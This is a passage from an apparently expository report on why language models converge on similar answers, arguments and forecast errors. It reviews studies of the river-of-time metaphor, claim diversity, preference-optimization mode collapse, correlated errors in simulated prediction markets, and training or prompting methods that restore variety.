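Some of the repetition is real. When Jiang and colleagues used a word-picking method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. If 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas also scored that high, then at least 43% to 52% of all pairs must have repeated an idea, even if every repeated idea scored above 0.8. This bound is rough because the 61% comes from pairs by the same model and the other rates come from a mixture of models.

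### Rivers, weavers and long answers

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models in two dimensions and saw two main clusters. Answers in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 note what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Among the original 43 models' answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The second cluster came largely from reducing the embeddings to two dimensions for a chart, but the river did dominate the answers.

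The percentages add up to more than 100 because 132 answers gave several metaphors to choose from, and most of these answers came from five of the models. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 with these answers included and 1.9 among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor. Counts of the arguments in forecasts could be inflated in the same way. A model that lists many considerations may seem to add variety to a panel, even if its estimate rests on the same argument as the other models' estimates.

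The choice of time as a topic also favoured finding repetition, since answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that Claude could classify.

They also point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so people's answers might well be as repetitive as the models'. *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some through an online crowdsourcing service, but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. But Kayser-Bril describes a study by Emily Wenger of Duke University, published in January 2025, in which people's answers were much more diverse than those of language models.

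### Seventy million claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted claims instead of comparing whole answers, which is closer to measuring the arguments in a rationale. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, wording the request 200 ways for each topic. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, about 41 per answer, and a smaller program grouped claims that implied each other.

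A larger sample nearly always contains more rare claims, so comparing raw counts would be unfair. Wright and colleagues therefore trimmed the samples until each covered about the same share of the claims expected from its source. For comparison, they processed up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic in the same way.

| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Large models, from memory | 724 |
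| Medium models, from memory | 910 |
| Small models, from memory | 1,130 |
| All models, from memory | 940 |
| All models, with search results in the prompt | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google search results | 3,110 |

(The figures for model sizes and for search results in the prompt are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between individual language models.)

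The web pages were about 19% more varied than GPT-5's answers. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was often too small to cover as large a share of their claims as the sample of GPT-5's answers did. Newer models generally gave more varied answers than their predecessors, except in the Qwen family. The largest gains came with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3, both released in 2025, so the comparison with web search may already be out of date.

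Small models made more varied claims than large ones, which matches the finding in the previous section that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more of their training text. They didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the small models' extra variety may be error. For example, if ten small models each give a different wrong date for the same battle, they add ten claims to the count, while ten large models that all give the correct date add one.

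Supplying search results raised the effective number of claims by about 70%. In the World Cup forecasts, by contrast, models with web search turned to the same betting odds. The difference probably lies in what the models read. Wright and colleagues matched each of the 200 requests with its own paragraphs and shuffled the order of the relevant ones, so the models saw varied material. Retrieval also helped most on topics where the search results were varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across groups of topics arranged by country. Giving every forecaster the same 30 articles, or the same market price, would probably not bring this benefit.

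A high count can also hide repetition of the most important arguments. Suppose 200 answers each make 41 claims, consisting of the same four main points and 37 claims that appear in no other answer. The effective number of claims is then about 4,900, more than for the web pages. The real data had some of this pattern. On four topics for which Wright and colleagues show the most common claims, the fifth was only about half as frequent as the first, and the leading claims were broad and familiar. For a panel of forecasters, the number of members who rely on each main argument is more useful to know than the total number of different claims.

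### Stock answers to everyday questions

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports the main results of a 2026 study in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and collected 127,918 answers. When Collier asked which book would change the reader's life, 73% of the answers named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning*. Asked what to study, 90% recommended computer science, and on how to invest $10,000, 98% of the answers that made a specific recommendation chose an index fund. Models told to avoid the obvious answer agreed on another one.

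These figures do not all show the same problem. An index fund is standard advice for a small investor, and a panel of human financial advisers might agree on it almost as strongly. Recommending the same book to 73% of readers is much harder to justify, because no single book is right for everyone. The advice to study computer science resembles a forecast, because it depends on which skills employers will want several years from now, and an error would affect a great many students at once.

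Collier sent the questions directly to the models, without the standing instructions or memory of past conversations that a chatbot normally has. According to Neely, details about the user's situation changed the answers, so people who describe their circumstances probably get more varied advice than these figures suggest. An independent recount of Collier's data produced slightly different numbers but the same pattern.

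Smaller tests show that agreement depends heavily on the question. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a tool that asks 12 models for their top three choices, such as the best castles in Ireland, and tells each model to give an independent opinion. A model scores 1 if its list exactly matches the consensus of the other eleven, and a matching item in the wrong place earns half credit. Scores averaged about 0.42 and ranged from 0.32 for Claude Haiku to 0.59 for a DeepSeek model. The models were well short of unanimous, though many were small, cheap versions.

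In *Why AI gives everyone the same name* (2026), Schipper looked at what happens when people act on such answers. Schipper gave 19 models ten naming tasks, in 505 runs, and nine of the models settled on names like Ledgerly. On GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code, the number of projects called Ledgerly rose from 10 to 803 in 2026. Most of their creators presumably did not know that so many others had received the same suggestion. Analysts in different organisations who ask a model for the main risks to a forecast could also receive the same answer without knowing it, and might later take one another's reports as independent support.

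### Recurring arguments in forecasts

There is much less evidence about the reasons models give for their forecasts. Forecasters also have stock arguments, including the base rate, the status quo and regulatory delay, but it is hard to say how often these recur across models. The closest evidence is Lorenz and Fritz's coding of simulated experts' rationales and the World Cup study's count of references to betting odds, both described earlier.

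Any count of recurring arguments would also have to account for the prompt's influence. For example, if all of Metaculus's own bots mention the status quo, they may only be following a reminder about it in their shared prompt. A researcher could remove the reminder and see how often the argument still appears. The researcher would also need human forecasters' answers to the same prompt to know how much repetition is normal.

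Some repetition is desirable. Nearly every good forecast about Skarvik should mention how earlier tidal stations fared, and a panel that ignored this to be original would be worse. A stock argument does harm when it is wrong or takes the place of something more important.

Crowding out is difficult to detect because measures of repetition cover only what the models wrote. Among the 70,000 historical events, Kayser-Bril noticed that the fall of Rome in 476 appeared hundreds of times and the fall of Angkor in 1431 never did. If the company behind Skarvik is close to bankruptcy and no forecaster mentions it, a list of the panel's arguments won't show the omission. Someone has to compare the list with an outside source, such as the local news or a human expert's list.

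### From reasons to numbers

Forecasters who give the same reasons can still give different numbers. Two forecasters might both note that a planned station has a slow permit and an empty site. Two of nine earlier stations opened on time, which is a chance of 22%, or odds of 2 to 7. One forecaster might stay at 22%, reasoning that most of those stations also had slow permits and late starts, so the record already reflects these problems. The other might treat the two problems as new evidence against an on-time opening, halve the odds for each, and reach 1 to 14, or about 7%.

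Both forecasters could write the same rationale. The 22% estimate is right if the successful stations had also not begun building at this stage, but 7% may be closer if they had. Neither forecaster mentions when those stations began building, so coding their arguments would not reveal that they disagree. This may be one reason why the kinds of reasoning in Lorenz and Fritz's study explained so little of the variation in the estimates.

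Different arguments can also lead to nearly the same number, as four did in the Halvik example. If two forecasters both move from the 22% base rate to 7%, they may both have relied on the slow permit, or one may have relied on the permit and the other on the company's unrelated money troubles. The combined forecast should be lower than 7% only in the second case, where it should be just under 2%.

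The two estimates of 7% are identical in both cases, so only the rationales could show which case applies, and an analyst has reason to read them before deciding whether to extremize. Reading them helps only if the written reasons are the ones that produced the estimates, which is uncertain for language models. The analyst also has to compare the facts the rationales describe, not just their wording. A rationale that cites a slow permit and one that cites an unhelpful ministry may describe the same delay, and two that cite "regulatory delay" may refer to different permits from different agencies.

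## Training experiments on why models converge

Comparing rationales can show that forecasters share an argument, but not where they got it. The overlap has five likely causes, and several can act at once.

| Possible cause | How it could make answers alike | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping pretraining text | Models learn the same facts, arguments and misconceptions | Indirect |
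| Preference optimization | Training concentrates probability on the answers raters like best | Good, for repeated answers from one model |
| Low-randomness sampling | At a low temperature, a model nearly always gives its likeliest answer | Good, for repeated answers from one model |
| Training on other models' outputs | A model picks up the habits of the models that wrote its examples | Suggestive |
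| Shared retrieved evidence | Forecasters read the same price or article | Some, from tests with and without search |

Most of these experiments compare repeated answers from one model, so they are weaker evidence about why models from different companies agree. In the retrieval studies described earlier, World Cup forecasters with web search turned to the same betting odds, while varied search results made models' claims more varied. To test the effect of shared training text directly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of writing, and none of the experiments below does this.

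### How preference optimization narrows answers

Before preference optimization, a model already gives some probability to every possible answer. Researchers call these probabilities the reference policy, π_ref. Training looks for new probabilities, π, that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the old ones. It maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones, and β sets how much that counts. The two sums combine into one:

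−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

Dividing π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) by its total over all answers, Z, turns it into a set of probabilities and changes the expression only by a constant. The expression is then −β times the KL divergence between π and those probabilities. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets match. The optimal policy is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

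Because the reward is in an exponent, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, training multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e⁵, or about 148. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a model that narrows this way has correctly solved the problem its developers set, so a better training algorithm would not prevent the narrowing.

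The rewards usually come from people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard reward model sets the gap between two rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out what happens when raters disagree. If 80% of them prefer one of two answers, the odds are 4 to 1. If the reference policy gave both answers the same probability, the trained model's odds of giving the preferred answer are 4 to the power 1/β. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the odds are about a million to one.

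Even a slight majority preference has a large effect. Suppose 55% of raters prefer rationales that open with a base rate to rationales that open with recent news, and the model wrote both equally often before training. With β at 0.1, it would open with the base rate 88% of the time after training.

Researchers disagree about which part of the training objective reduces diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL term, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward and argues that the KL term counteracts it. The formula is compatible with both accounts. With no KL term, a model could earn the maximum reward by always giving one top-scoring answer, and at the usual small values of β the term is too weak to keep the model from coming close to this. Developers cannot simply raise β, because a high value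 also keeps the model close to its less helpful starting point.

### Why raters' taste for familiar text matters

If several answers earn exactly the same reward, the optimal policy keeps them in their original proportions. Three equally good arguments with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would keep those probabilities relative to one another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after a prompting method, argue that such ties rarely survive because people prefer text that feels familiar. They write the reward as

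r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

plus noise. The first term is the answer's real quality. The second uses the probability the model gave the text before preference optimization as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

Training therefore raises the old probabilities of equally good answers to a power above 1. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most familiar argument now makes up more than three quarters of the answers, up from half, although it is no better than the others.

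This can also make separate models more alike, but only if they started with the same favourite. Two models with the original probabilities choose the same argument 38% of the time before cubing and 64% after. If the second model instead starts with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and so favours a different argument, cubing lowers agreement from 34% to 27%. Preference optimization could therefore turn a mild shared habit from overlapping pretraining text into strong agreement between companies' models, or it could equally make models with different habits easier to tell apart.

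Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal ratings for correctness, the more typical answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model they used to measure typicality. Some of this preference may be good judgement, because clear, well-organised text is probably also more typical, and the pairs were matched only on correctness.

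The estimates are also hard to convert into a power. They measure typicality per token (a small piece of text), but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 in the formula, and with β at 0.1 the power is only about 1.06. For an answer of three tokens, the power would be 2.9, if raters' taste in long answers carries over to very short ones. The ratings are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for a power as large as 3.

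Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that raters like such answers, so even a perfect estimate of their preferences would include this bias.

### RLHF and the variety of summaries

Researchers observed the narrowing before they had worked out most of this theory. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained two versions of LLaMA 7B, a small early model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version.

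The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the other model's. But the two models scored about the same on a measure of how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another. Contradiction is the more relevant kind of difference for a panel of forecasters, so the greater similarity of the RLHF summaries is weaker evidence about forecasts than it may seem. Kirk and colleagues also saw no meaningful loss of variety in early tests on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

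RLHF had a clear benefit too, since the RLHF model wrote better summaries, including of news articles unlike anything in its fine-tuning.

One of Kirk and colleagues' results conflicts with the formula for the optimal policy. Under the formula, raising β should pull the model back towards its more varied starting point. When they raised it, the summaries got worse, as expected, but also less varied. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, so the formula indicates which way training pushes the model but doesn't reliably predict the result.

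### Correlated errors in a simulated market

Similar wording need not mean similar mistakes. Begin and colleagues measured the mistakes directly, in the simulated prediction market described earlier. An automatic market maker sells shares in each of two possible answers to a question. If it has sold q₁ and q₂ shares, the price of the first answer is

exp(q₁/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

with b set at 100, so buying an answer raises its price. In the main version, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B start with $100 each and trade in random order, for three rounds on each of 50 questions. Each copy sees the current prices, picks an answer and states its confidence. If the confidence is above the price, the copy spends a share of its money equal to the gap. It keeps its gains and losses from one question to the next, so accurate traders gain influence.

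Suppose both answers start at 50 cents and the first trader is 90% confident in the wrong one. It spends $40 on that answer, pushing the price to about 66 cents. A second trader with the same view then pushes it to about 74 cents. The market corrects such a mistake only if other traders disagree, and the copies seldom did. Their errors had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.68 regardless of market size, so adding copies barely changed the effective number.

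The shared prices do not explain most of this. When copies of Llama answered separately, their errors still had a correlation of 0.59.

To find the cause, Begin and colleagues compared models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They used Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, and a second pair of models from Princeton University.

| Model | Training so far | Error correlation | Accuracy |
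|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining only | 0.36 | 58.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.56 | 64.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | The same, then DPO | 0.80 | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 67.9% |
| Tulu 3 70B | The same, then DPO | 0.75 | 78.1% |
| Princeton 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.18 | 54.3% |
| Princeton 8B | The same, then DPO | 0.64 | 58.8% |

In all three comparisons, the correlation rose sharply after DPO. For ten copies of the larger Tulu model, the effective number fell from 1.9 to 1.3. A final stage of training on problems with checkable answers raised the 8B model's correlation only from 0.80 to 0.83, a change within the margin of error.

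The Princeton comparison shows the largest rise but is the least convincing. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, and the model scored only 54.3% before DPO. Copies that mostly guess have nearly uncorrelated errors, so the starting figure of 0.18 may reflect guessing more than useful variety. Begin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and rely on Tulu for their main estimates.

Their conclusion that preference optimization is the main cause goes a little too far. At 8B, the correlation rose by 0.20 between the pretrained model and the supervised one, almost as much as the 0.24 that DPO added. (The pretrained model answered from worked examples in its prompt, so that first step is not a clean comparison.)

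### Does a higher correlation make the panel worse?

When the panel consists of copies of one model, the correlation of their errors measures how consistently the model answers each question. A rise in this correlation can therefore be harmless to a large panel. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering wrongly on each of 30 questions out of 100, and a 20% chance on each of the other 70. One copy is right 62% of the time, and the errors of two copies have a correlation of 0.32. A majority vote of many copies gets the 70 easier questions right.

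Now suppose training makes the model more consistent, so that the chances of a wrong answer become 95% and 5%. One copy is then right 68% of the time, and the correlation is 0.78. A majority vote still gets the same 70 questions right, but it is no longer much better than a single answer.

These invented numbers are close to the real ones for the pretrained Llama model and the 8B Tulu model after DPO. Some of the rise in correlation may therefore have come from training that gave a single answer most of the accuracy that voting used to add. The panel still loses information, because an 80–20 split among the copies before training would have shown a user that the model was unsure, while a 95–5 split afterward is a much weaker sign of doubt. This loss matters more for probability forecasts than for quiz answers.

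### Temperature, roles and mixed models

A low temperature also makes a model answer more consistently, so Begin and colleagues varied it for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Temperature | Error correlation | Effective number, ten copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 69.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 69.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 61.9% |

They consider temperature a contributing cause but not the main one, because the effective number stays below 2 at every temperature that preserves accuracy. But lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation by 0.31, more than DPO did in either Tulu model. The two causes are also closely related, because for a one-token answer, raising the probabilities to the power 3 is the same as dividing the temperature by three.

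At a temperature of 1.5 the effective number doubles, but accuracy drops by more than seven points. The extra variety comes largely from noise.

Begin and colleagues then tried to make the market's traders differ in other ways. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as a sceptic, a Bayesian or a subject expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised the effective number from 1.6 to 2.1. The market's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a gain well within the margin of error. Giving the copies different temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.8, lowered the correlation about as much but reduced accuracy to 66.0%. Roles made the errors less correlated without an obvious loss of accuracy, a better result than personas achieved in the expert simulations described earlier. Many of those personas specified only a job and a field, rather than a way of reasoning as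 a role such as "sceptic" does.

Errors were least correlated between different models. Four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B) answered the questions separately. Repeated runs of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average between runs of different models was 0.40.

At a correlation of 0.40, ten different models have an effective number of 2.2. A panel of five Llama copies and five Qwen copies contains 20 pairs of identical models, so its effective number would be lower, about 1.9, if Llama and Qwen differ as much as the average pair. Begin and colleagues give 2.3 for a mixture of the two, which would require a correlation of only about 0.2 between Llama's errors and Qwen's. Mixing two models may therefore be no better than giving one model ten roles.

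The correlation of 0.40 between different companies' models is the closest these experiments come to explaining why separate models agree. Begin and colleagues suspect shared knowledge from pretraining, but differences in question difficulty could also be responsible. They did not compare different companies' models before and after DPO, so it is unclear whether preference optimization brings separate models closer together or only makes each one more consistent.

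The quiz questions came from a public set called TruthfulQA. Models trained on similar writing are especially likely to share the misconceptions it covers, and they may also have seen the questions during training. Quiz answers are also weak evidence of how models judge uncertain events. The largest model tested was released in 2024 and had 70 billion parameters. No one has published a replication of any of these findings on a leading model of late 2026, and outsiders could not easily attempt one because the major companies do not release versions from each training stage.

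### Supervised fine-tuning and borrowed answers

Later work attributes more of the convergence to supervised fine-tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, through the same three stages. At each stage they sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

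| Change in variety, as a share of the pretrained model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Remaining | 38% | 34% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the Think version as it stood after its supervised stage, then learned from a broader set of examples, including answers by several OpenAI models. It regained some of the lost variety, but DPO then removed much of it. DPO removed little variety from the Think version, presumably because little was left.

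This comparison is the best evidence that training on other models' outputs narrows a model's answers, but it doesn't isolate that cause, because the two sets of examples differed in content and format as well as in the number of models that wrote them. Karouzos and colleagues could rule out one other explanation, that the answers narrowed because the Think version reasons at length before it answers. When they switched that reasoning off, its answers became less accurate but no more varied.

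The poems of the 70B Tulu model changed in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues scored their variety at 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so each stage cut it by about half. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow answers, though. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a fine-tuned model's answers can be less or more varied than the examples it learned from, depending on the model and the data.

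Different companies' models could also become alike if the companies fine-tune them on answers from the same third model, since they would all pick up some of its habits. None of these experiments tests this, but it would fit the near-identical mistakes of the Google and Writer models described earlier.

Some of the decline in variety comes from models giving fewer wrong answers, which is not a real loss. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by taking tasks with checkable answers and measuring variety again among the correct answers only. On tests of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On mathematics 57% to 64% remained, and on one set of programming problems less than 10% did.

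Their results also show when narrowing harms a panel. On school mathematics problems, a majority vote of 16 answers improved the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points but the finished Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model's single answers were already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate than its single most likely answer. Many of the models' most common answers were the misconceptions the questions test for, and voting makes the most common answer win more often.

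### Training that preserves variety

The training objective causes much of the narrowing, so several teams have changed it. The simplest way to keep variety is to skip the stages that remove it. A third version of Olmo, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think version.

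*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed the pairs of answers that a model learns from. DPO usually contrasts the best-scoring answer with the worst. The paper's method, DivPO, contrasts the most unusual of the good answers with the most common of the bad ones. On a task of listing five keywords for a story, DivPO gave 74.6% more variety than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score. The trade-off was worse on full stories, which had 15% more distinct words with a 2% lower score, or 30% more with a 7% lower score, depending on how far down the quality ranking an answer could be and still count as good.

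They also had models invent people, each with a name, home city and job, much as researchers produce personas for simulated panels. Llama 3.1 8B named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid. Averaged across the three attributes, 8.5% of values were unique after one form of DPO and 54% after the matching form of DivPO, at about the same quality. A broader range of invented experts might help a simulated panel, but only if the model's forecasts depend on who the expert is.

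*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a training method that rewards variety as well as quality. The model writes several answers to each request, and a separate program judges which ones mean the same thing. Darling then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. A good answer that repeats half of the others gets about half the reward of an equally good one that repeats none, and a bad answer gets little reward however unusual it is.

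The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B performed after each kind of training. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred Llama's answers to those of a fixed comparison model.

| Further training | Distinct answers per request | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Darling beat ordinary reinforcement learning on both variety and quality in this test, and did so again with a 70B model (4.26 distinct answers against 2.31, and a win rate of 80.4% against 73.3%). Li and colleagues think that rewarding variety led the model to explore more during training and so to find better answers. The higher win rates may also partly reflect a bias toward unusual writing in GPT-4o's judgments. When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the original 70B model named Amazon four times out of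 four, while the Darling version named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the reward so that the optimal policy gives every good answer the same probability. An answer that the model rarely gives needs a bonus equal to β times the logarithm of the common answer's probability divided by its own. If β is 0.1, an argument with a probability of 0.2 needs about 0.09 more reward than one with a probability of 0.5 for the two to become equally likely. They report that the method increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Equal probabilities suit a search for new molecules but would suit a forecaster less well, because a far-fetched scenario judged acceptable would appear as often as the most plausible one.

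Developers can also restore variety after training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes resetting some of a finished model's layers to their pretrained values, which made the outputs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models substantially more varied while keeping quality high. All these methods require access to the model's weights, so people who use ChatGPT or Claude cannot apply them.

None of these teams tested forecasts of future events. Slocum and colleagues came closest, by measuring how well a model's probabilities matched its accuracy. The KL term in the usual objective both rewards spread-out answers and discourages departures from the reference policy. Their method weights these two effects separately. When 80% of raters prefer one of two equally likely answers, a weight of 0.1 on spread gives trained odds of a million to one in favor of that answer. Raising the weight to 0.5 lowers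 the odds to 16 to one, and a weight of 1 gives 4 to one, which matches the raters' split.

They found that a moderate weight on spread worked best and that a high one reduced quality. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, DPO left a 7B Mistral model more overconfident than before. Slightly more weight on spread made the model more accurate and better calibrated than the DPO version. But the probabilities in that test were the model's internal scores for the letters A to D, while most language-model forecasters write out a percentage after a page of reasoning.

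## Ways of drawing varied estimates from one model

People who can't retrain a model can still get different numbers from it by repeating a question, rewording it, translating it, telling the model what to assume, or requesting several answers at once. These methods improve a forecast only if the average of those numbers is more accurate than a single answer, and most tests have found small gains or none.

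### Second guesses from one person

The idea of asking one source twice comes from psychology. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, give the original results as mean squared errors:

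| Second guess made | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |

The second guesses were worse than the first, but averaging the two reduced the first guess's error by 8% when people made both guesses together and by 18% when they made them three weeks apart. The ambiguity decomposition implies that a person's two guesses typically differed by about 19 percentage points when made together and 23 when made three weeks apart. After three weeks, people had presumably forgotten their first answer and started afresh. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with several hundred students and found that averaging helped in both conditions.

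Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, looked for a way to get this benefit without the wait. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half the students then simply guessed again. The others followed four steps:

1. Suppose that the first estimate is wrong.
2. Look for reasons, such as a mistaken assumption.
3. Decide whether those reasons make the first estimate too early or too late.
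4. Give a new estimate on that basis.

Averaging a student's two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with the four steps and by 0.3 points without them. Averaging one student's estimate with another student's improved it by 7.1 points.

Averaging in a second estimate helps most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If an event happened in 1800 and the estimates are 1810 and 1775, the second is 25 years off, but the average is only 7.5 years off. A second estimate on the opposite side helps if it is less than three times as far off as the first, while one on the same side helps only if it is closer than the first. The students' two estimates fell on opposite sides 13.6% of the time with the four steps and 7.9% without them.

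*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a critique of the study, argues that the four steps mainly stopped people from repeating their first answer. The advantage disappears with accuracy measures that don't depend on how often people repeated themselves. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight studies, including their own, in which averaging one person's estimates increased accuracy. The critique disputes only whether people need special instructions to get this benefit.

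### Repeated runs of one model

A model that answers the same question in two separate calls can't remember its first answer, much like the people who waited three weeks before making a second estimate. But the model's knowledge doesn't change between calls, and Aitchison and colleagues argue that a second answer from the same model adds only a fraction of what an answer from a different, equally good model would.

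In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) tested repeated guessing on ten models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4. The models estimated how many marbles or coins fit in various containers, 15 quantities for 2024 such as Ford's vehicle sales, and Kamala Harris's share of the presidential vote in each state. The researchers took the median of 30 answers at a temperature of 1 and compared it with the model's single answer at a temperature of 0. The median was the best method, or tied for best, on all three sets of questions.

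The size of the gain depended on the model. On the marbles and coins, the typical error of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 6.55 times the true value to 0.49 times, but GPT-4's fell only from 1.04 to 1.00. Much of the benefit probably came from discarding absurd answers, so a model that seldom gives them would benefit less. For GPT-3.5, the mean of the 30 answers was off by 1,588 times the true value and the median by 0.64 times. Taking the median also didn't remove bias that the answers shared, since the election forecasts still leaned towards the Democrats. The benefit was less consistent in a further test on the 2025 German election.

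Forecasters that search the web vary in another way, because each run may find different evidence. *Run agents twice for fun and profit*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,367 questions. Each run had a Brier score of 0.130. Averaging both with one run of Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of GPT-5.4 lowered the score to 0.125, but this doesn't show how much the second Opus run contributed. Each run cost about $0.55 per question.

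One question was whether the lower house of Brazil's parliament would approve a long-delayed environmental bill by the end of the year. The first run made 17 searches about the bill's number and its progress through parliament, and forecast 30%. The second found that Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate conference, which gave politicians a reason to act. It forecast 35%, and the bill passed. Averaging the two forecasts improves the Brier score by less than 0.001 compared with the average of the two runs' scores. The fact about COP30 was more useful, because a person reading both rationales could have given it much more weight.

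### Rewording, and arguing both sides

Rewording a prompt is easy and can change a model's accuracy without adding any knowledge. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) compared five simple wordings on 200 questions and reports Brier scores, averaged over 14 models, from 0.246 to 0.279. Four of the five wordings did worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. When the prompt had the models reason in writing first, all four wordings tested scored about the same.

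In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison. They added 37 instructions to a plain request for a probability and tested them on 100 ForecastBench questions with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models. The table shows how much some of these instructions changed the Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement.

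| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
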